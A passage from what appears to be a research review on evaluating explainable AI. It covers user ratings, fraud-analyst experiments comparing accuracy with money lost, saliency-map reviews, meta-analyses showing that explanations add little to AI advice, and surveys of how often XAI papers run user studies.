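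| Shymanski and colleagues (pensions) | Not significantly | Yes, for two of three ratings | Yes, after every answer |
| Shymanski and colleagues (chess) | No | Not tested | Yes, after every move |
| Baer and colleagues | Broadly | Weakly, with fully correct explanations | During practice only |
| van der Waa and colleagues (decisions) | No significant differences | No | During practice only |
| van der Waa and colleagues (predictions) | For naming the factor, not for predicting | No | No |
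| Kim and colleagues | Not for wrong answers | Not tested | Partly, if they opened the sources |

Users' ratings were most strongly related to their performance in the pension experiment, where people saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey immediately afterwards. The relationship was weaker in the two studies that gave feedback only during practice, and absent in the predictions about insulin, where people got no feedback.

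The navigation raters never saw anyone play, but they had the map and could work out where a message would lead. The trust reversal in the nutrition experiments also fits. People who could see the true fat content put more trust in the examples, and those who could not see it caught more mistakes with the examples than with the other design.

Feedback alone isn't enough for people to judge an AI's accuracy correctly. At the end of each insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues asked people how often the AI was right. Their average estimates were almost identical, at 75.2% and 74.8%, although the true figures were 100% and 66.7%. The second group overestimated the AI even though they had practised with feedback that showed them its mistakes.

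Giving participants feedback on their scores also defeats much of the purpose of asking for ratings. Their ratings may simply reflect the scores they just saw, and a team that can show people their scores already has the measure the ratings were supposed to replace. The navigation study suggests a more practical approach, in which raters know the right answer and judge explanations meant for people who don't.

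Ratings probably also depend on whether participants can compare designs. The navigation raters judged three messages for every map, so a vague one stood out. Participants in the chess and pension experiments saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who has read only placebic explanations has no reason to know what is missing. But comparison seems to make ratings more sensitive without making them more accurate. Participants in Kim and colleagues' and Zhong and Negre's experiments also saw several versions, and their ratings were still a poor guide to which ones worked.

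### What ratings are good for

Measuring whether people like a system requires asking them or watching what they do. If a film service wants to know which explanations its customers enjoy, the high satisfaction scores in Zhong and Negre's study are a direct answer, because no further fact about enjoyment could make the ratings wrong.

Willingness to use a system is nearly as simple to measure with ratings, as long as it means willingness at the time of asking. Whether people come back depends on their later behaviour. Zhong and Negre mention the likelihood of reuse as another way to measure satisfaction, but note that it requires a long-term experiment, which they did not run. A good rating is a reasonable first sign that people will use a system, but records of actual use are better evidence.

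Comments are often more useful than scores for finding flaws in a design. After the insulin experiments, several participants said they hadn't understood what a highlighted factor meant, and several complained that the explanations gave no causal reason for the advice. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that their chess explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Designers can fix such problems without knowing whether they affect users' accuracy.

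Ratings may also help predict how much people will rely on an AI. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated answers with explanations more highly, accepted them more often and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. In the insulin study, participants said that the examples inspired trust, and people who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people without explanations. Their decisions were not significantly better, because a third of the advice was wrong. A rise in reported trust is therefore a reason to check how often users accept the AI's mistakes.

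## When a simplified decision task also misleads

A team can measure experts' real decisions and still reach the wrong conclusion if it simplifies the wrong part of the task. Two linked experiments on online fraud got different results with the same three explanation methods and the same three professional analysts. In the 2021 experiment, the analysts were most accurate with no help from the AI. In the 2022 experiment, the AI's risk score made them faster and more accurate, but explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

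### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues studied a large online retailer whose AI scores every transaction for fraud risk. Software approves low-risk transactions and declines high-risk ones, and analysts decide the cases in between using details such as the addresses, the items and the card's history. The experiment was application-grounded because the analysts were doing a version of their own job.

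They reviewed transactions in three stages, first with only the transaction details, then with the AI's score added, and finally with an explanation added too. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter; the last two are feature attribution methods for models built from decision trees.

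| What analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate sales declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 |

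Showing the score reduced accuracy by 11 points, a significant drop at the .10 threshold Jesus and colleagues used (p = .08). Each explanation method raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. The researchers had chosen their sample sizes to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of about 7 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 14 (calculated from the published figures).

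Jesus and colleagues concluded that information from the AI made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most positive ratings, although they were least accurate with it. They rated LIME worst for helping them decide faster, perhaps because the same feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations.

### What the 2022 experiment changed

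In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues aimed to make the task more like the analysts' daily work. Four of them had also worked on the 2021 experiment.

| Design choice | 2021 | 2022 | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15%, the real rate among reviewed transactions | Changes how much each kind of mistake affects accuracy, and may change how analysts behave |
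| Main outcome | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes | A method can reduce cheap mistakes and increase expensive ones |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst | Without the third option, analysts have to guess when unsure |
| Comparison conditions | Details only; score only | Also explanations with random or irrelevant features | Shows whether the content of an explanation matters |
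| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Small samples miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether explanations raised the ratings |
| Interviews | None | All three analysts | Can reveal that analysts ignored the explanations |

The results looked very different:

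| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate sales declined | Money lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
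| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score now raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = .03). Compared with the score alone, no explanation method significantly changed accuracy or the money lost. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision.

Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion about explanations, but the evidence for a reversal is stronger for the score. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raised it by 6 in the other, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The pooled effect of explanations went from about 7 points to about zero, and chance alone could plausibly produce that change. (Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe the accuracy gain from explanations in 2021 as statistically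 significant, whereas Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.)

Nobody tested the design changes one at a time, so the experiments can't show which ones mattered. The analysts had also done a similar task before, which may have changed how they used the score. The published figures do show how much some of the design choices could matter.

### Half fraud or 15% fraud

With two options, accuracy depends directly on the mix of cases:

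accuracy = share of fraud × fraud caught + share of legitimate sales × legitimate sales approved

Applying this formula to the 2021 results shows what would have happened if the analysts had behaved the same way but only 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent.

| What analysts saw in 2021 | Reported accuracy, about 50% fraud | Recalculated accuracy, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
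| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% |

In the balanced sample, analysts did better with the details alone than with any explanation method, but at the real rate of fraud they would have done better with every explanation method. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a team that chose the option with the highest result would have rejected explanations in the first case and adopted one in the second, based on the same analyst decisions. The score comes last at the real rate too, so the change in the proportion of fraud can't explain its harm.

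A different mix of cases may also change how people decide. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the rate of cancer was not the only difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

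The fraud analysts showed the opposite pattern. They caught 25% to 36% of the fraud in the balanced sample and 38% to 49% in the realistic sample, across the same five conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that in 2021 the analysts may have expected the usual low rate of fraud and done worse because the sample didn't match it. The two samples may also have differed in difficulty.

Some evaluations still use balanced samples. For example, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) compared a language model agent with a fraud classifier by plain accuracy on a balanced set of cases.

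### Counting money instead of mistakes

Because accuracy does not reflect what each mistake costs, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions.

They estimated that a legitimate sale is worth four times its price to the retailer, because the customer's later purchases are worth another three times the price. Declining the sale doesn't lose all of that. The customer has a 50% chance of paying another way and a 90% chance of coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. Approving a fraud costs three times the price, once penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud are included. Therefore:

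dollar regret = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate sales declined) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

Suppose analysts review 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, with each of two explanation methods. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds approved | 9 | 6 |
| Legitimate sales declined | 9 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
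| Cost of approved frauds | $2,700 | $1,800 |
| Cost of declined sales | $720 | $960 |
| Dollar regret | 10.1% | 8.1% |

Both methods lead to 18 mistakes, but method A costs the retailer $660 more. Which method is better also depends on the prices of the missed frauds. If the nine frauds that analysts miss with method A were for $40 each, and the six they miss with method B were still for $100 each, method A's regret would fall to 5.3%, making method A the better choice.

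Similarly, in the 2022 experiment, analysts were most accurate with LIME but lost the most money with it. They declined fewer legitimate sales than with the score alone (8% against 12%) but caught less fraud (39% against 49%). None of these differences was significant, so the figures don't prove that LIME was worse, but they show that methods can rank differently on accuracy and on money lost in real data.

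Accuracy has another weakness when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average price, that policy would have had a dollar regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts' in every condition.

The weights in the formula are partly guesses. For example, it assumes a 50% chance of losing a declined sale because the data couldn't show how often customers paid another way. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of values for each weight, and no combination produced significant differences between conditions. The analysts also said that their priorities change with the client and the time of year, so one formula can't fully capture what they are supposed to achieve.

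### Explanations with no useful content

An explanation might improve decisions just by making people slow down and look again. The study used random and irrelevant explanations to test this. The random ones listed features picked without regard to the AI's score, and the irrelevant ones listed facts such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. Analysts lost about as much money with these as with the real explanations.

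This comparison matters more when explanations seem to work; here, the real ones had no detectable benefit. Guo and colleagues analysed a task in which people had to detect deception, and found that highlighting random words reliably improved their decisions. Researchers who had only compared real highlights with none could have credited the explanation method with a benefit that random highlights also provide.

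The analysts could tell real explanations from empty ones, and were significantly less confident in their decisions with the random and irrelevant lists than with the real explanations. They said they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone, and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations. But greater confidence didn't come with better decisions, and both confidence and losses were highest with LIME.

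All of these comparisons could also reflect practice or fatigue, because the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order. They began with the details alone, then got the score, and then went through the explanations one method at a time, ending with the random and irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features because TreeSHAP came first, before they had learned to ignore explanations that didn't help.

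The option to pass on a case also affects the speed results. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst always decides these cases correctly but needs ten more minutes. The score cut the share of cases that analysts passed on from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per decision. Most of the delay from explanations, by contrast, came from the analysts' reviewing time. Some of them checked the listed features against the transaction, which they might not do in their normal work.

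### No benefit or too little data?

The 2022 experiment found no evidence that explanations reduced losses, but this does not establish that they didn't. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the experiment's statistical power for decision time but not for dollar regret. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 90% intervals for the analysts' losses, which can be used to estimate how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

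Analysts using the score alone lost 9.2% of possible revenue in this later analysis (interval 6.8% to 11.2%), slightly more than first reported. With TreeSHAP they lost 9.7% (interval 7.8% to 11.6%). TreeSHAP could therefore have cut losses by up to about 2.4 percentage points, or a quarter, or raised them by up to about 3.4 points, or more than a third.

Pooling the three methods narrows this range to between a 1.3-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase. Explanations in general are therefore unlikely to have a large benefit, but a one-point reduction would still matter to a retailer with many transactions. Reliably detecting a reduction that small for a single method would take nearly 10,000 transactions per condition, about 20 times as many as the analysts reviewed.

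Pooled across the three methods, explanations had close to zero effect on accuracy, with a 90% interval of about 3 points either way. Losses are harder to estimate precisely because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive ones can change the total. Using losses, the more realistic measure, therefore requires a larger experiment.

Martin and colleagues also trained machine learning models to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen, with and without explanations. The models' losses ranged from 7.1% to 10.3% with explanations and were 9.7% without, and the differences were not significant. This fits the idea that the explanations contained little extra information. But each model was trained on only 1,000 transactions and tested on 500, all from the 2022 experiment, so this analysis is also short of data.

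The study used the only three analysts available for this work, and more transactions would not make up for having so few. A statistical model that allowed for differences between them gave the same main results for speed and accuracy. That makes it less likely that one unusual person produced the findings, but it can't show how other analysts would respond. In the interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked them, and a different team might contain more people of either kind.

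The null result also applies to a narrow use of explanations. The analysts worked for one retailer, saw explanations only as lists of features, and received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment. They reviewed mainly transactions that were hard for the AI to classify. They told the researchers they would have liked to see how the highlighted features compared with their team's past decisions, and how accurate such explanations had been on earlier transactions. Neither experiment tested explanations with that information.

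## What many experiments show together

The fraud analysts worked for one retailer, and each of the other experiments also tested only one kind of task, so the gap between easy measures and decisions might be specific to those tasks. In reviews of many experiments, which cover a broader range of tasks, explanations help more often when people study the AI than when they make decisions, and adding explanations to AI advice improves decisions very little on average.

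### Saliency maps in 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. It excludes self-reports and covers only performance, such as accuracy, speed or the ability to find faults in the AI.

She divided the studies by what the task made people think about. In an AI-focused task, people work out something about the model, such as what it will output or whether it relies on a caption instead of the picture. In an image-focused task, they answer a question about the picture itself, such as which species of bird it shows. There were 37 AI-focused studies, 27 image-focused ones and four that were both. The AI-focused group includes debugging as well as forward simulation, so not all of its tasks are proxy tasks.

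Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. The maps had a positive effect in 26 of these, no detectable effect in 33 and a negative effect in 14. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies found different results in different conditions.

Müller does not report these totals separately for the two kinds of task, but her list of studies makes it possible to count them (leaving out studies with both kinds of task):

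| Task | Studies with a no-explanation baseline | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-focused tasks | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Only those where people predicted the AI's output | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Image-focused tasks | 15 | 5 (33%) |

Even the five image-focused successes are weak evidence that saliency maps improve decisions. One study compared the maps only with randomly chosen parts of the image. Two used the maps before a test to teach people to tell similar categories apart. In a chess study, one type of map helped experienced players choose moves, but two other types made them play worse. In the fifth study, doctors looked for diabetic eye disease, and the maps made them more accurate when the disease was present but less accurate when it was absent.

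Results also varied a lot among AI-focused tasks. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues that asked people to predict the AI's output. Saliency maps helped when the AI had learned a misleading shortcut and when it correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it kept confusing two similar classes. She attributes this to the fact that a saliency map shows which part of an image the AI relied on, but not how it interpreted that part. If an AI confuses two species of fox, the map highlights the fox whether the answer is right or wrong.

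Computed scores did not reliably identify the useful maps either. Fourteen of the studies compared such scores with human performance, and Müller writes that the two typically diverge. Deliberately distorting the maps also had surprisingly little effect on how well people did. For instance, people guessed the age of a face about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones.

### Right and wrong predictions

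In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong. In image-focused tasks, they helped only when it was right.

The first pattern makes sense if people expect an AI to find the same images easy as they do. Someone who sees an obvious photograph of a dog will guess that the AI will label it "dog", and this guess is correct whenever the AI is. A map can therefore improve the guess only when the AI is wrong, for example by showing that the AI relied on the background. When the AI is right, an odd-looking map may lead people to expect a mistake that doesn't happen.

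In an image-focused task, people need to find the evidence in the picture. A map of a correct prediction often points to that evidence, while a map of a wrong prediction can draw attention to the wrong place or make a healthy area look diseased. Müller notes that older research on visual inspection also found that highlights help when they are correct and do harm when they are not.

Proxy tasks could seriously mislead researchers about how an explanation affects real decisions. A team that tested a saliency map with forward simulation might find that it helped people anticipate the AI's mistakes, and conclude that it would reduce overreliance. But in real decisions, the same map might help only when the AI's advice was right.

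However, the evidence for the image-focused half of this pattern is thin. Müller cites five publications for it. Two are the teaching studies, and two others contain experiments that she classes as AI-focused elsewhere in the review. She lists only the eye disease study as one where the AI's accuracy changed the effect of the maps.

### Why the task may not be the cause

Nobody randomly assigned these studies to AI-focused or image-focused tasks. Researchers chose the task along with the images, the participants, the AI and the comparison condition, and any of these could have produced the difference in success rates. A researcher who wants to show off a new method may also choose a task that suits it.

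The success rate for AI-focused tasks depends on the mix of studies. Nine of the AI-focused studies with a no-explanation baseline asked people to find faults or biases in the AI, and eight of them found a benefit. Without these nine, the success rate falls from 66% to 57%. Explanations helped in nine of the 15 studies in which people predicted the AI's output and in five of the 15 image-focused studies, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .27 by Fisher's exact test). Even the gap between all AI-focused and all image-focused studies is borderline (p = .06), and these tests treat the studies as independent although several come from the same publication.

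The counts are also crude. A study counts as a success if it found a benefit in any condition, so studies with more conditions have more chances to succeed. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of human performance. She also warns that the boundary between her two categories is unclear. For example, she classes accepting or rejecting an AI's prediction as AI-focused, although people also do this when they make decisions with AI advice.

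To show that the task causes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to predict or decide, and use the same images, AI and explanations for both groups. Müller found that individual studies rarely used more than one task, so the nutrition and apartment experiments are better evidence about the difference than her much larger collection, even though neither randomly assigned people to the two tasks.

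### What explanations add to advice

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. Two cover decision accuracy, and both separate the effect of explanations from that of the AI's advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27.

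Accuracy varies more in some experiments than in others, so both express each result as a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) / standard deviation of accuracy between people

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanations compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice and explanations compared with advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
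| Participants in the second comparison | 999 | 7,706 |
| Heterogeneity in the second comparison (I²) | 57% | 50% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what sampling error would produce.

People do much better with advice and explanations than with no AI, but nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the advice. In many of these experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy is around ten percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 is an improvement of about one point, for instance from 70% to 71%. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably.

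Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as whether it assigned people to groups properly and whether it dropped many participants from the analysis. Explanations had an average effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15.

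Haag also compared feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for a different output. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Schemmer and colleagues included the nutrition experiment. The effect of adding explanations in that experiment is 0.50, with an interval of −0.01 to 1.02, when calculated from the number of people rather than the number of answers, so it narrowly misses statistical significance.

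Schemmer and colleagues found that, compared with working alone, AI help with explanations improved people's decisions about text (0.72) but not about tabular data (0.01). This comparison includes the effect of the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that explanations work better for text. The difference may also come from the tasks rather than the kind of data. Seven of the eight tabular results came from predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, which is hard for both people and AI. The eighth came from a task about income and showed a large improvement (0.78).

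### A null result and a positive one

The income result comes from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), which found no clear benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found large benefits in two experiments. Both teams compared explanations with advice alone, using a separate group of people for each, but their experiments had little else in common.

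| | Income and reoffending | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 crowd workers | 48 Siemens factory workers | 113 US radiologists |
| Question | Does this person earn over $88,000? Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Is this board defective? | Is there a lung lesion? |
| Advice without explanation | The AI's prediction | A score from 0 to 100 | A score from 0 to 100 |
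| Explanation | An if-then rule | A heatmap | A heatmap |
| AI's error rate | 16% and 31% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Effect of adding explanations | Not significant | +7.7 points | +4.7 points |

(The error rates for the last two tasks are calculated from the AI's published detection rate and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which the two gains refer to, is the average of the share of faulty cases that people catch and the share of faultless cases that they clear.)

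In the income task, advice improved accuracy significantly, but adding a rule to the advice did not produce a significant further gain (p = .28). But Schemmer and colleagues list average accuracy as 70% with advice alone and 73% with a rule. That three-point gain is larger than the average effect in either meta-analysis, and the data are compatible with anything from a one-point loss to a seven-point gain. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so their income result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that explanations don't work.

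Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis lists the reoffending result as a significant loss from explanations (60.0% with explanations against 63.9% with advice alone), the worst effect in that comparison. Yet Alufaisan and colleagues reported no significant differences between groups on this task, with every p-value above .75, which is difficult to reconcile with a four-point drop. If the listed figures are wrong, the error distorts the meta-analysis's average effect of explanations, which would be about 0.15 without this result.

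The benefits in the other two experiments are far above average, at roughly 1.0 standard deviation for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Both groups were looking for something that has a location. A heatmap shows a factory worker which part of the board to compare with the picture of a faultless board beside it. A rule about a defendant's past offences can't be checked this way because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. This fits both Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability and Müller's view that saliency maps should help most when the main difficulty is knowing where to look.

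Expertise is a less likely reason for the difference, because heatmaps still improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers.

The heatmaps may have helped partly by making an awkward score easier to interpret. Participants without heatmaps had only the score, and the researchers told them that anything below 90 suggested a fault. A score of 85 out of 100 was therefore a warning, although it looks reassuring. Comparing the heatmaps with a plain "defective" or "faultless" verdict would show how much of the benefit came from easier interpretation.

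### More agreement or better judgement?

The two heatmap experiments both improved accuracy, but people's responses to wrong advice moved in opposite directions.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

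Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, which is what designers hope for. Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They performed better overall because the AI was right on 90% of the X-rays, so the extra agreement was usually with correct advice. As in Müller's image-focused studies, the heatmaps helped them when the AI was right.

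All the figures for wrong advice depend on very few images. The AI's published scores imply that it made five mistakes on the 200 circuit boards and five on the 50 X-rays. The factory workers' improvement may therefore be due more to those five boards than to any general effect of heatmaps on overreliance, and the radiologists' seven-point decline could easily disappear with five different X-rays.

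With heatmaps, the radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI alone on one measure of accuracy and worse on another. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8%, slightly above the AI's 82.2%, but they were right on about 79% of the X-rays, while the AI was right on 90%. The radiologists found more of the lesions than the AI did (90% against 71%) but raised many more false alarms. Heatmaps left their detection rate unchanged and reduced false alarms from about 32% of healthy X-rays to 23%.

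### How much effects vary

The average effect of explanations is a poor predictor of their effect in any particular system. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting. The interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is ten percentage points, that range is from about six points worse to seven points better.

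When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68 from the larger meta-analysis, I² fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect barely changed (0.10). This suggests that the effect is small in most settings and that a few experiments account for much of the variation. But removing the most extreme results makes any set of experiments look more consistent. Designers may also learn the most from the extreme results, if those come from tasks where explanations really do help or harm.

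Both meta-analyses also pool overall accuracy, which can hide large differences in how people respond to wrong advice. The two nutrition designs would look almost equivalent in such an analysis, although people caught more of the wrong advice with examples.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether simulation scores or ratings predict which explanations improve decisions, because both pool only decision accuracy. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output. Because the average effect is small, answering that question would also take many participants. If two explanation designs differ by one percentage point in decision accuracy, an experiment with 50 people per group will often rank them wrongly, and a proxy that ranked them correctly could appear to have failed.

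## What researchers measure in practice

The two meta-analyses of decision accuracy could use only nine and 27 articles, out of a literature of many thousands. Several surveys of the wider literature have estimated how many papers test explanations on people. Their estimates range from 0.7% to 22%, largely because they examined different sets of papers in different ways.

### How many papers involve people

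The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They reviewed the 253 by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128 of the other 237. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

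This figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation treats them all as having no human study, though the search could easily have missed some that had one. The second set of search terms included "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" and "interview", but not "study" or "participants". An abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched, and neither would a paper that described its user study only in the main text.

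Other reviews suggest that the search missed many papers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 82 papers with user studies in healthcare alone, even after excluding studies with simulated AIs or participants who had no relevant knowledge. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the true share would be at least 3.3%.

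Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested anything with people. That is a fair defence of their main point, that most XAI researchers don't run such tests. But the factor of ten is an illustration, and their data don't rule out a larger error. Reading a random sample of 100 unread papers would have told them much more. They could expect to find about ten human studies if the true share among the unread papers was 10%, and about one if it was 1%.

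Some of the 18,254 papers may not belong in the total. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which experts can check without a user study, but they think such papers are a small minority. They also point out that about 6% of the papers they reviewed were off topic, and that removing the same share from the total barely changes the result. However, the reviewed papers all had abstracts that mention human evaluation, so the off-topic rate among the rest may be higher or lower.

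An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), gives a much higher figure. It covered 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, and 22% of them reported user studies, according to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). Suh and colleagues say the reviewed papers came from leading AI conferences.

The most recent count falls in between. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies.

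| Survey | Papers | How it identified human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from all fields, past decade | Search terms in the title or abstract, then a manual review of 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 from 2014–2020 | Systematic review | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | Language model answering questions about each paper | 11% |

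To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 random paper-question pairs by hand. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of them (88%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 97%). The pairs were spread over 20 different questions, so they give almost no information about the model's accuracy on any particular question.

The model's errors matter more for the 11% figure than for the figures on common practices. If it had mislabeled 12% of the papers without a user study, the figure would have been 12% even if no paper had one. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the model was probably more accurate on this question, perhaps because researchers who run a user study usually say so. The true share could still be a few points higher or lower.

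The drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that researchers now test on people less often, because the two surveys cover different conferences as well as different years. The topics have also changed. Of the newer papers, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations. Much of that work aims to help scientists understand how networks operate, and a user study might add little to it. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Even if none of these papers had a user study, removing them would raise the share only to about 14%.

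For machine learning research, between one paper in ten and one in five is a much better guess than one in 140. The share is probably higher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. Moshkovitz and colleagues left HCI conferences out of their survey, but they note that user studies are more common there, citing Lai and colleagues' 2023 review of research on decisions made with AI.

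### Evaluation without people

Most of the other papers do evaluate their explanations in some way. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, five times the share with user studies. The language model's mistakes affect this figure less than they affect the user-study share. If the model gave the wrong answer 12% of the time in both directions, the true share of papers claiming to test faithfulness would be about 58%.

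The researchers used the language model only to collect what papers claimed about themselves, not to judge whether the work was sound. Faithfulness also has no single test. One kind of test scrambles the learned parameters of the model being explained and checks whether the explanation changes. A second alters parts of the input, and a third retrains the model. An explanation method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

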